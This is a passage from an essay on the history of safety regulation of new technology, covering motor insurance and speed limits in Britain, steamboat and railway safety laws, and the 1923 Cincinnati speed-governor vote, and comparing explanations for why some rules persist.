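A negligent driver was already liable for injuries, but this was little help to a victim if the driver had no money. Morrison said that in many cases a court had convicted the driver but the injured person, or the family of someone killed, could not get damages.

The 1930 bill therefore required anyone using a motor vehicle on the road to have cover for other people's claims for death or injury. Most would buy insurance, but large companies that preferred to carry their own risks could provide a bond or similar security instead. Drivers would have a certificate as proof, and those without cover faced fines and imprisonment.

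Morrison kept the scheme narrow to avoid complications. It did not cover damage to property, and an injured person still had to show that the driver was at fault. It also did not help people hit by stolen cars. Government, local authority and police vehicles were exempt.

Insurers opposed compulsory insurance in principle, but they agreed to help design a workable scheme. They said they would not raise premiums merely because of the new law, and would wait to see what happened to claims. Colonel Ashley, the previous minister, pointed out that an insurance company could now decide whether a poor man was allowed to drive. Morrison had no solution and admitted this was "the one fly in my ointment".

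### The return of the speed limit in 1934

Oliver Stanley, Morrison's second successor, told the Commons in 1934 that the hopes of 1930 had "been largely falsified". Accidents had fallen for two years but then returned to about their 1930 level. Stanley still agreed that the old limit had been unenforceable and did not want a general limit at any speed. Hansard's *Road Traffic Bill* sets out his case for a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas only.

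Stanley argued that speed mattered most where unexpected things happened. A driver doing 50 through a town might be perfectly safe if everyone else took equal care. If a child then ran into the road, an inquest might blame the child. "But does it really matter very much whose fault it was?" Stanley asked. A driver doing 20 or 30 would have a chance of stopping in time. He said three quarters of pedestrian deaths occurred in built-up areas, and about half of the pedestrians killed were children or old people.

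This was a better argument than Salter's, because it did not depend on showing that fast drivers were reckless. It also partly answered Morrison's main objection. A law against dangerous driving can punish a driver for misjudging the conditions, but it does much less about a driver who judges them reasonably and then meets someone who makes a mistake.

The Royal Commission had opposed a limit for built-up areas because they were hard to define (Hansard (1934)). Stanley's solution was to count any road with a system of street lighting as built-up, so drivers could usually tell where the limit applied without signs everywhere. Councils could ask to exempt a lit bypass or to include an unlit village street. Before passing the bill, the Commons made local authorities responsible for putting up and maintaining the signs needed to carry out the minister's directions, according to Commercial Motor's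 *Road Transport Activities* (1934). Stanley admitted he had not consulted the two associations of local authorities that had given evidence against such limits (Hansard (1934)).

The bill also introduced a driving test, which the motoring organisations said they would fight to the end. Stanley accepted that a reckless driver could behave well long enough to pass. He thought the test would help mainly by making new drivers learn the rules of the road, since many bad drivers did not know they were doing anything wrong. Existing drivers had to take the test only if a court ordered it after a conviction for careless or dangerous driving.

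### What the death figures show

The new limit took effect on 18 March 1935. The table gives deaths in selected years. The figures up to 1931 come from Hansard (1932), the 1932 figure from The Spectator's *Death on the Roads* (1933) and the 1934 figure from Commercial Motor. The last figure comes from the United Press Association's *Reduction in Britain*, which reported 822 fewer deaths in 1935 than in 1934.

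| Year | People killed on British roads | Speed limit for ordinary cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 4,886 | 20 mph |
| 1928 | 6,138 | 20 mph |
| 1930 | 7,305 | 20 mph |
| 1931 | 6,691 | None |
| 1932 | 6,667 | None |
| 1934 | 7,343 | None |
| 1935 | About 6,520 | 30 mph in built-up areas from March |

Deaths and traffic both rose quickly while the 20 mph limit was still law. The number of licensed vehicles in Britain rose by 16 per cent, from 1,976,000 in August 1928 (Hansard (1929)) to about 2,287,000 two years later, while deaths rose by 19 per cent. The death rate stayed close to three a year for every thousand vehicles, as one would expect if hardly anyone was obeying the limit.

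Salter had expected the abolition of the speed limit to cause more deaths. In 1931, the first year without the limit, deaths fell by 8 per cent, but recorded injuries rose by 14 per cent. Abolition may have changed driving little, since people were already ignoring the limit. Compulsory insurance could explain some of the rise in recorded injuries, because victims now had more reason to report an accident. Stanley thought publicity about dangerous driving and a drop in the number of vehicles explained part of the fall in deaths.

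The 30 mph limit was probably not the only reason for the 11 per cent fall in 1935, which came despite growing traffic. Casualties in the first three months of that year were already 6 per cent lower than a year earlier, even with 12 per cent more vehicles (Hansard (1935)). The limit applied for only the last two weeks of that period, so it cannot explain most of the early improvement. New pedestrian crossings and the road safety campaign may have helped. The driving test became compulsory only in June, and then only for new drivers.

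National totals cannot separate these effects because they do not record how far people drove, and the annual statistics of the time did not give the causes of accidents. A better test would compare deaths on lit and unlit roads before and after March 1935, and check whether drivers slowed down. The figures still show that the rise in deaths before 1931 happened under a strict limit, and that abolishing it did not lead to an immediate surge.

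Road deaths began their long decline much later. UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout* puts the peacetime peak at 7,985 deaths in 1966, a year after the government introduced a general limit of 70 miles an hour, and credits the later fall to a mixture of laws, better roads and safer cars. Britain recorded 1,556 road deaths in 2025, according to Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026). Before the 1965 limit, cars had faced no general limit on open roads for more than thirty years, since Morrison abolished the earlier one.

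### Why number plates and insurance lasted

In the Irish debate of 1924, deputies complained that a blind man could get a driving licence and that everybody broke the speed limit. None of them complained about number plates. British critics of the 1903 Act also concentrated on speed.

Number plates were cheap and did not restrict what a car could do. A plate identifies a car equally well at 12 mph or 70, so Parliament did not have to revise the rule as engines improved. As cars improved, however, the 20 mph limit took away more of their usefulness. Attempts to build a speed limit into the car itself met the same objection, and Cincinnati's voters rejected one in 1923.

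The police could also use plates to trace a vehicle's owner, and someone injured in an accident could use them to find out whom to sue. The government used registration to identify whom to tax. Revenue from vehicle licence duty rose from £1.2 million in the year to March 1915 to £31.5 million in the year to March 1935 (Hansard (1936)). By 1930 the duty came to about £12 a vehicle each year, many times the original registration fee, so low cost alone cannot explain why the system lasted. By then the government would have lost a large source of income if it had ended registration.

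Insurance cost drivers more than number plates did, but it protected them from claims that could ruin them. Drivers who already had a suitable policy paid little or nothing extra at first. Insurers had opposed compulsory cover, but it brought them customers, which gave them a reason to defend it. Accident victims benefited most, and anyone proposing to abolish the requirement would have had to tell them to rely on the driver's savings again.

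Driver licensing also lasted, but in a much stricter form. The 1903 licence was little more than a receipt that a court could take away. The 1930 bill required applicants to declare any dangerous disability, and the 1934 Act added the test. Both times, Parliament largely exempted existing licence holders, so the new requirements fell mostly on future drivers, who had no organisation to speak for them.

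## Inspection and compulsory safety equipment on steamboats and railways

Rules on steamboat boilers, railway brakes and the couplers that join railway cars became stricter over time, as did those on driving licences. The US Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838 and strengthened it in 1852 and 1871. In 1889 Britain began requiring railway companies to install safety systems, and the United States followed in 1893.

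### The weak steamboat law of 1838

Steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries used high-pressure boilers, which sometimes burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and five other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a federal law was hard to pass because boat owners opposed it, members of Congress doubted they had the power to pass it, and nobody agreed on why boilers burst.

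After a boiler explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to research the causes of such explosions. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

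In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety Act that year. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine boilers twice a year, but the Act did not define a safe boiler. Owners paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, his only income from the job, so he had good reason not to be strict. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure.

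The 1838 Act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the Act on explosions or deaths.

### Boiler tests and licensed engineers from 1852

The reference article *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before Congress acted again. In July 1852 at least 70 people also died in the wreck of the Henry Clay, which had been racing another boat on the Hudson. Congress passed the new Act 33 days later.

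Inspectors now had to test every passenger boat's boilers each year with water at one and a half times their working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack during the test instead of exploding. The Act also capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and made engineers and pilots get licences.

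Western boat owners supported some of these changes. They wanted the government to pay for inspections, and the Act granted this. It also dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

Langlois and colleagues estimated yearly rates of explosions and deaths per person-mile (one passenger or crew member travelling one mile). The totals below are those rates multiplied by their traffic estimates.

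| Western rivers | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles (billions) | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1837–44 | 74 | 777 | 6.0 | 130 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 12.0 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 28 |

The death rate fell by 72 per cent between the last two periods, but travel had been getting safer for decades before the new Act. Explosions fell from about 38 per billion person-miles in 1825–29 to about 9 in 1847–51. To allow for this, the three economists projected the earlier trend forward. Their projection implies about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but only 47 happened. The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860.

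These estimates count only explosions on the western rivers and leave out fires, collisions and sinkings, which helps explain why they include only 238 deaths for 1852. The traffic figures are reconstructions, and the paper is a first draft in which a few numbers are inconsistent. One large explosion can also distort a year's death toll. A supporter of the Act boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the first seven months of 1853. The economists' figures imply only 10 deaths in all of 1853, but 114 in 1854.

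Better equipment also spread just before the Act. The most important device was probably the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat stood at a dock. Older pumps stopped when the engine stopped, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Franklin Institute's findings. The economists suggest that this kind of research may have done more for safety than regulation.

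Tests for an earlier improvement, beginning in 1848 or 1850 instead of 1852, showed no significant effect. The Act therefore probably saved lives, but nobody can say exactly how many, because the pumps and gauges came into use at nearly the same time.

### The Sultana and the central inspection service

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, mostly Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prison camps, and an estimated 1,700 died. It was badly overcrowded and had a poorly repaired boiler, although the 1852 Act already required inspections. The main failure was in enforcement, which Congress had left to local officials.

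Congress waited six years to reorganise the system. The 1871 Act put inspectors under a central Steamboat Inspection Service and set common qualifications for them. It also extended licensing to captains and other officers, updated the boiler rules and let inspectors limit the number of passengers. The Coast Guard later took over these duties and still inspects passenger vessels. The 1871 Act is therefore durable in the sense used here, although almost all the boats it covered were very different from modern ferries.

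### British inspectors who could only advise

Britain's railway inspectors investigated accidents and recommended precautions, but for decades they could not force a company already running trains to adopt them. By the 1870s they were pressing for three systems. Block signalling keeps a train out of a section of track until the one ahead has left it. Interlocking connects points and signals mechanically, so that a signalman cannot set them for conflicting routes. A continuous brake acts on the whole train instead of only the engine and the guard's van. The inspectors wanted an automatic version that would apply itself if part of the train broke away.

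Parliament first relied on publicity, with Acts of 1871, 1873 and 1878 that required companies to report accidents and their progress in adopting the three systems, according to Hansard's *Bill 97 Second Reading*. In March 1877, after an accident near Warrington, the Board of Trade wrote to the London and North Western Railway but could only "most seriously" urge it to reconsider its brakes, according to Hansard. That August, the Board wrote to all companies that there was no reason for further delay.

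Twelve years later, progress was very uneven. According to figures the minister confirmed in Hansard in June 1889, 18 per cent of rolling stock on English lines had no continuous brake and another 22 per cent had one that did not meet the Board's conditions, so about 60 per cent complied. In Scotland, 40 per cent of vehicles had no continuous brake. Ireland's four principal railways together had one engine and six vehicles with a suitable brake.

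### Armagh and the Act of 1889

On 12 June 1889 a Sunday school excursion train stalled on a steep slope near Armagh in Ireland. The railway official in charge decided to divide it and take the front part on first. The train's continuous brake was not automatic, so it stopped working on the ten rear vehicles when the crew disconnected them from the engine. A hand brake and some stones under the wheels failed to hold the vehicles, which ran back about a mile and a half and hit the next train, killing 80 people and injuring about 260.

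The inspector, General Hutchinson, repeated the manoeuvre with a similar train and found that the hand brake could have held the carriages if someone had applied it fully and kept it on, so he blamed the official for the immediate cause. But his report, transcribed in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002), also found that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. Block signalling would have kept the second train at the station and made the impact much less severe.

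Hutchinson had given the same company the same advice in 1878, after two parts of another divided train collided. The company said then that it was only experimenting with its brake, but it was still using that brake in 1889. Hansard records that the company worked just 23 of its 518 miles of line on the block system and had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements.

Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board of Trade, had little parliamentary time for a new law. His first bill also covered the couplings on goods wagons. Railway workers had to step between the wagons to use them, and some were killed. He dropped the coupling provisions in July because of what he called "very large and persistent opposition" (Hansard). One MP said the resistance came more from private wagon owners than from railway companies. When Francis Channing, a campaigner for railway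 safety, proposed a milder version in August, Hicks Beach refused it because he had promised to leave couplings out (Hansard).

Another MP, John Brunner, objected to letting officials choose equipment for railway managers. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* dealt with this by describing what a brake had to do without naming a particular type. The brake had to act instantly, apply itself if the connection failed, work on every vehicle, be in daily use and be durable. Lord Balfour told the Lords that several brakes already in regular use met all these conditions (Hansard). The Act also helped poorer railways to comply by letting companies borrow money for the work on terms that could give the new lenders priority over old ones.

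The Act became law on 30 August, 79 days after the collision. It gave the Board power to order all three systems and set a deadline for each company, but change took time. A year later the Board had still not issued the brake order for the Armagh company, although the company had promised to comply (Hansard). In June 1891 an MP said that the company had put only 16 more miles on the block system during 1890, and had met the usual interlocking requirements in 125 of 473 cases (Hansard).

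Companies eventually complied, and historians have credited the Act with ending serious accidents from inadequate brakes. The power to order these systems is still on the statute book for Northern Ireland (*Regulation of Railways Act 1889*). In Great Britain, newer safety regulations cover brakes and collisions.

### Couplers and brakes on American railways

American freight trains were especially dangerous for their crews. Brakemen stepped between moving cars to couple them and rode on top to work the hand brakes. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that 2,660 railway employees had died and 26,140 had been injured in the year to June 1891. Coupling accounted for nearly 16 per cent of the deaths and over 36 per cent of the injuries.

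Railways in the United States already had some safer equipment. By 1880, they had fitted the Westinghouse automatic air brake to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. In 1889 about 95 per cent of passenger cars had automatic couplers, but only about 6 per cent of freight cars did.

In March 1893 President Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act, formally titled *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*. From January 1898, cars used in interstate traffic had to couple automatically on impact, and trains had to have enough power brakes for the driver to control their speed without brakemen. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. The Act let the railways' own association set the standard height of couplers, but a federal regulator would set it if the association failed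 to. American cities later relied on a privately written wiring code in a similar way. The Act also stopped railways from arguing that a worker injured by illegal equipment had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

The regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, used its power to extend the deadline by two years and then by seven months, to August 1900. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) presents the delays as evidence of the industry's power, whereas the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* explains that railways could not afford to withdraw so many cars during an economic depression. Both explanations may be right. The delays left thousands of men working with old equipment, but by mid-1901 about 98 per cent of freight cars had automatic couplers.

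Automatic couplers had to fit each other to protect railway workers. On 5 August 1900, days after the final deadline for installing them, a brakeman named Johnson lost his hand while joining an engine to a dining car in Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but the two makes would not connect. Two lower courts ruled against him. In 1904 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them, holding that railways could choose any design as long as the couplers worked together. Congress had already written this rule into an amending Act in 1903.

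In *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, the economic historian Mark Aldrich gives death rates for the workers most at risk. His figures for braking cover deaths from falling from cars and hitting overhead obstructions.

| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| United States, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
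| United States, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| Britain, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

American coupling deaths fell by 55 per cent in 12 years. In Britain, where Parliament had dropped the coupling clause, they fell by 21 per cent from a much lower starting point. The comparison favours the American law, but over half of the American fall came by 1895, years before the Act's deadline. Some of that early progress may have come from railways preparing to comply, and some had begun before the Act. Total deaths among American trainmen rose again after 1895, so the new equipment did not make the job safe in other respects.

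### From voluntary device to legal duty

The more successful laws came after someone had measured a known hazard and leading firms had then used a device that reduced it. Britain's inspectors measured hazards in their accident reports, and the Interstate Commerce Commission did so in its first statistics. The firms' use of these devices gave legislators evidence from daily operation. The Brighton railway, for example, published a list of serious accidents that its automatic brakes had prevented (Hansard).

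The Armagh rail disaster of 1889 made it easier to find parliamentary time for a law that officials already wanted. The Board of Trade had set out its conditions for brakes 12 years earlier, so its president, Hicks Beach, did not have to devise a policy in the weeks after the crash. In the United States, brakemen mostly died one at a time, and no single disaster led to the Safety Appliance Act of 1893. President Harrison instead cited the yearly casualty figures and raised the matter in four successive annual messages to Congress.

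The law set a deadline, or let officials set one, so firms could replace equipment in stages. A regulator later raised the standard as better equipment spread. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the American law of 1903 required power brakes on at least half the cars in a train, and the Interstate Commerce Commission raised this to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910. The Commission could make these increases without a new vote in Congress.

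The steamboat Act of 1838 followed a disaster too, but Congress had not settled on a test that inspectors could apply. Officials could also go wrong by favouring a particular product. Under the 1852 Act, the Treasury introduced a patented boiler device called the Evans safety guard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the resulting dispute as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service. Requiring a pressure test or compatible couplers left more room for better designs.

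### Whether firms would have adopted the devices anyway

Many firms adopted these devices before the law required them to. Steamboats were getting safer before 1852, and most English railway carriages had suitable brakes before Armagh. Aldrich notes that American railways began fitting the new freight equipment after 1888 because it raised productivity as well as safety. The laws therefore account only for the adoption that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

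This share was probably large for freight couplers. A railway that fitted them gained little until other railways did the same, because freight cars travelled over many companies' lines. If 6 per cent of cars had compatible couplers and cars met at random, only 0.36 per cent of couplings (0.06 × 0.06), or about one in 280, would join two cars that both had them. Even at 50 per cent, three couplings in four would involve at least one old coupler. Cars did not meet at random, so a railway could do better within its own fleet, but a common deadline gave every company more reason to invest.

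Harrison reported 47 styles of coupler in use, and Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* says that having so many choices slowed adoption. The managers who bought cars also tended to choose cheap ones without safety equipment. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before Congress strengthened employers' liability in 1908, so managers had little financial reason to buy safer cars.

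The objection is stronger for brakes on English passenger trains. A company could protect its own passengers without waiting for others, and the share of carriages with good brakes might well have continued to rise without compulsion. But some companies had barely started fitting them. The Armagh company had known for 11 years that its brake could not stop a divided train, and it did not promise to replace it until 80 people had died.

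## Why some rules fell and others stayed: the explanations compared

Between 1889 and 1896, Parliament forced railway companies to install better brakes and freed motor cars from most of the rules on road locomotives. There are five common explanations for why some rules last and others do not: more people used the technology and wanted the rule gone, the industry lobbied against it, legislators had written it for a different machine, nobody could enforce it, or a disaster (or the lack of one) decided whether it stayed.

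All five explanations fit some of the cases, but that is not enough to establish any of them, because the same cause may also have been present where a rule survived. The rules that lasted are therefore as important a test as the famous repeals.

### Growing numbers of users

Few people mind a restriction on a rare machine, and legislators pay attention to large groups of voters. If both are true, legislators can be expected to repeal a restriction once enough people use the machine.

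Some restrictions on motor vehicles were repealed as the vehicles became more common. In Maine, the number of registered cars grew almost fifteenfold between 1905 and 1913, and the legislature began undoing its ban on cars on Mount Desert Island in 1911. Britain had more than two million motor vehicles on its roads when Parliament abolished the 20 mph speed limit.

In other cases, lawmakers relaxed the rule before the technology had many users. Britain exempted cars from the old locomotive rules in 1896, when about thirty vehicles took part in a national celebration. Parliament eased the purchase terms for electricity companies in 1888 because investors wanted to enter the business, though nobody was then using the powers Parliament had already granted. The farmers who complained about banning orders in 1865 did use steam engines, but there were few such farmers.

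This explanation would no longer predict when a rule will fall if we also counted people who only hoped to use or sell the machine, because almost every new technology has such people from the start.

Adoption also cannot explain why drivers accepted number plates, or why Parliament brought back a speed limit in 1934, when far more people drove than in 1903. The burden a rule puts on each user must also be part of the explanation.

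### Industry pressure and the Cincinnati vote of 1923

The lobbying explanation is that firms are better organised than the people a restriction protects. Firms lose sales under the restriction and can easily combine to fight it, while the people it protects are scattered and may not know that they benefit. Legislators hear mostly from the firms, so they drop the restriction or never adopt it.

The motor industry's campaign in Cincinnati, Ohio, is one of the clearest examples. The historian Norton (2007) writes in *Street Rivals* that American states had tried to keep cars to about the speed of earlier traffic, and that the median state limit for cities in 1906 was 10 miles an hour. From 1917, the speed limit in Cincinnati was 8 miles an hour in the business district and 15 in residential areas. Drivers generally ignored these limits, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased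 Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*.

In June 1922 a committee led by a lawyer, Eli Frankenstein, announced a petition for a city ordinance on speed governors, mechanical devices that would stop a car from going faster than 25 miles an hour. The police would seal each governor, and tampering with it would be an offence. All the committee's money, $1,392.66, came from a manufacturer named Walter Pentlarge. In 1915 he had hit a four-year-old boy with his car, slightly injuring him.

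About 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the city's population. Norton later said on 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that he could not swear all the signatures belonged to real people, but there were enough to put the ordinance on the ballot.

The opposing committee raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large companies, according to Cincinnati Magazine. That was more than five times Pentlarge's contribution. *The Creation of America's Car Culture*, an episode of the podcast The War on Cars made with Norton, says the local automobile club raised $10,000. The club wrote to every car owner in the city, calling the proposal "the most vicious ordinance" any community had ever voted on. In newspaper advertisements, it compared the ordinance to the Great Wall of China, arguing that it would keep out drivers from elsewhere. On election day, the club sent 400 people to the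 polling places to persuade voters.

Opponents also predicted lower property values and higher insurance rates. Their better argument was technical, that a speed governor could not limit a car coasting downhill in neutral. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council joined the opposition.

On 6 November 1923 voters rejected the ordinance by 92,427 to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine. The War on Cars gives slightly lower totals for both sides, but support was between 13 and 14 per cent on either count. The ordinance won about a third as many votes as the petition had signatures.

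It is hard to say how much of this defeat the campaign caused, because signing a petition takes little effort and nobody polled voters before the advertisements appeared. Doctors and trade unionists had no obvious commercial reason to oppose governors. Norton argues in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that the wider change in American streets came from an organised effort by the industry and not from "the choice of a democratic majority". The vote of more than six to one is some evidence against that view, but the ballot covered only governors, and the industry went on to seek much more.

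Norton argues that the vote, more than any other experience, taught the industry that it had to fight for the car's place in the city. Dawid (2012) writes in *Traffic Fatalities* that car makers in Detroit organised too, and that the industry began promoting traffic statutes to replace the common law, under which the driver usually bore the blame for a crash.

The Los Angeles traffic code of 1925 confined pedestrians to pavements and crossings. A national conference based a model ordinance on it in 1927–28, and American jaywalking laws descend from it, according to ITS International's *Walk, don’t walk, actually just don’t walk*. Paul Hoffman, a wealthy car dealer who led a private traffic commission in Los Angeles, had offered the city council the free services of Miller McClintock, a Harvard graduate student writing a dissertation on traffic. The council was not interested, but *The War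 on Cars* describes how McClintock drafted a code anyway and car interests pressed the council until it agreed.

So the industry that defeated a restriction in Cincinnati also obtained one on pedestrians that lasted for decades. Other businesses also sought restrictions on their rivals. Edison's company failed to get a voltage limit, but Mackinac's carriage operators got a car ban on the day they asked for it.

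Firms opposed most of the rules that fell, but they also failed to block some important ones. New York's lighting companies went to court to protect their overhead wires and still had to bury them, and British motoring organisations could not stop the driving test. Lobbying probably mattered most before a rule took effect, as in Cincinnati or when wagon owners got the coupling clause removed from the British railway bill of 1889. Once a rule was in force, the effects of lobbying and cost are hard to separate, because firms oppose most strongly the rules that cost them most.

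### A rule written for a different machine

Legislators write a rule for the machine they know but often word it broadly enough to cover later ones. The rule may then heavily burden the newer machine while giving the public little protection. On this explanation, legislators repeal the rule when they notice the mismatch.

The 1896 exemption for cars is the best example of lawmakers lifting a rule where it did not fit. Requiring an attendant on foot made some sense for a ten-ton engine but none for a motor tricycle. This mismatch explains why Parliament exempted cars instead of repealing the rule, and why traction engines gained nothing.

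However, legislators had sometimes understood the machine well. In 1878 Parliament dropped the red flag for the same heavy engines it had in mind in 1865. Graubünden's voters later lifted a ban that they had aimed at cars. The electricity case is less clear, because the purchase rule came from tramways and the fear of monopoly came from gas and water, which were different businesses. But electrical equipment had not changed enough between 1882 and 1888 to make the rule out of date.

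A change in the machine makes a rule obsolete only if the rule depends on what changed, such as how fast the machine can safely go. Number plates and steamboat inspections did not become obsolete when the machines changed.

### Rules that nobody obeyed

Another explanation is that legislators eventually repeal a rule if most people break it. Officials will not prosecute everyone, and selective prosecution looks unfair, so the law looks foolish either way. Morrison used this argument against the 20 mph limit in 1930, and a similar argument helped to soften the smoke rule in 1878.

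But weak enforcement also led to stricter rules, as it did with New York's overhead wires and the steamboat inspections of 1838.

American reactions to speeding show the same thing. Norton describes the low city speed limits as "almost unenforceable", and some residents concluded that cars needed governors, devices that limit a car's speed. In a 1926 survey by a magazine for city officials, 318 police chiefs favoured making governors compulsory and 161 opposed it, although the limits they suggested ranged from 20 to 55 miles an hour.

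A rule can also be unenforceable because the body that made it had no legal power to do so. The Ohio Court of Appeals (1916) held that the council of Fremont, another Ohio city, could not set its own speed limit for motor vehicles. During the Cincinnati campaign, a congressman predicted that the courts would reject the governor ordinance as unreasonable, but it never passed, so his prediction was not tested.

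Non-enforcement can help a rule survive. British drivers broke the 20 mph limit for years, and most suffered so little from it that they had no urgent reason to demand its repeal. Unenforceability makes a rule unstable in the long run, but legislators may respond by either abolishing the rule or strengthening it.

### Disasters and their absence

After a terrible accident, the public demands action and firms find it harder to object. Without one, people forget the danger and notice only the inconvenience. If this explanation is right, rules passed after a disaster should last and purely precautionary rules should be repealed.

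The cases support the first half of this prediction fairly well. Congress tightened the steamboat rules after 1852, successors to the brake rules that followed Armagh still apply, and steam locomotives never returned to Park Avenue. No comparable disaster led to the red flag, the purchase clause or the 20 mph limit, and all three fell.

Yet the rules requiring number plates and American railway couplers lasted without a famous accident to prompt them. Disasters also did not guarantee a good law or a quick one. The steamboat Act of 1838 was weak, and a new law came only long after the Sultana disaster.

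In Cincinnati, cars killed 103 people in 1923. That autumn, a thief in a stolen car hit and killed Marietta O'Donnell, a 20-year-old singer, as she waited for a trolley. The War on Cars reports that about 2,000 people surrounded the driver and threatened to kill him. Despite the public anger, speed governors did not win a majority. By 1934, the city's yearly toll had risen to 201.

Rules that followed disasters may also have lasted partly because a workable remedy was available, such as automatic brakes or electric trains. A speed governor that failed on hills was a much less convincing remedy. The cases include no clear example of a disaster followed by a rule that firms had no practical way to obey, so they cannot show whether public anger alone would keep such a rule in force.

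### How long policies usually last

Somebody found each of these cases interesting enough to write about. A more systematic study gives a different picture of how easily laws disappear. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced what happened to more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900 (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023).

The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Freitas-Groff looked at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A measure that wins 50.4 per cent of the vote probably has about the same public support as one that wins 49.6 per cent, and something as trivial as the weather could decide which one passes. If the measures that barely passed are much more likely to be in force decades later than those that barely failed, passage itself is probably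 the reason.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed.

Suppose that 100 measures barely pass and another 100 barely fail. A hundred years later, about 80 of the first group are law and about 20 are not. About 40 of those 80 would have become law even if they had first failed, and the other 40 are law only because of a few votes a century earlier.

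Failed measures did most of their catching up in the first years or decades. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill and Lang, 2023) used the same method to study this process in local votes on land conservation. Places where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more such votes, and passed about 0.28 more, than places where one barely passed. Supporters who narrowly lose often try again, but they do not fully make up for the defeat.

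Freitas-Groff points to research that found repeal is even rarer for US presidents' executive orders, although a president can revoke an order without a vote in Congress. That research does not show whether another president would have issued the same order anyway.

The referendum study found that passing a policy still made a large difference after 40 years, which is evidence against the idea that legislators usually repealed early restrictions. The difference varied little with the policy's topic or political leaning, and policies with large effects on public budgets lasted at least as well as minor ones. Even the Locomotive Act of 1861 kept nine of its 15 sections until 1930, at least on paper.

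The study found that policies were less persistent if they directly affected more people, received more news coverage before the vote or were likely to attract more interest afterwards. A rule on a fast-spreading machine may have all three characteristics, so the study does not show that restrictions on new technologies last as well as other policies. But the effect was modest, so it probably doesn't make most restrictions on technology short-lived. Taxes and Acts of Congress also differed somewhat from other policies, because measures that failed often passed later in a weaker form.

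Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention once the vote is over. Parliament's yearly renewals of the Motor Car Act fit this explanation very well. The end of Graubünden's ban fits it too, since repeated votes kept cars on the political agenda for 25 years.

The study found no evidence that policies created their own support over time, which conflicts with the idea that number plates lasted because police and tax collectors came to depend on them. However, a few policies could easily have built support without it showing in an average over hundreds. Number plates may also have survived through inattention, since critics of the Act concentrated on speed. The historical record is not enough to determine how much each mechanism contributed.

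### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why new technology is hard to regulate in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can still change a technology easily but does not know enough about its harms to choose the right rule. By the time the harms are clear, people and firms have organised their lives and investments around the technology, and changing it has become difficult.

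Parliament faced the early problem when it required the red flag. It had little evidence beyond anecdotes about horses, and the flag itself may have frightened them. Cincinnati is an example of the late problem. By 1923 the death toll was clear, but thousands of residents owned cars and many of the city's businesses wanted visitors to arrive by car.

The dilemma is more serious for some rules than for others. Parliament could require number plates early without knowing much about accidents, because plates would be useful whatever the main danger turned out to be. American railways fitted couplers late but could do so in stages.

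Collingridge recommended decisions that people could recognize as mistaken and easily correct. But the referendum study suggests that a law that is easy to repeal on paper may still last for a century because nobody has a strong reason to reopen the question. Early legislators who expect their successors to correct a poor rule may therefore be too optimistic, even if the technology is still easy to change.

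### Which rules people remember

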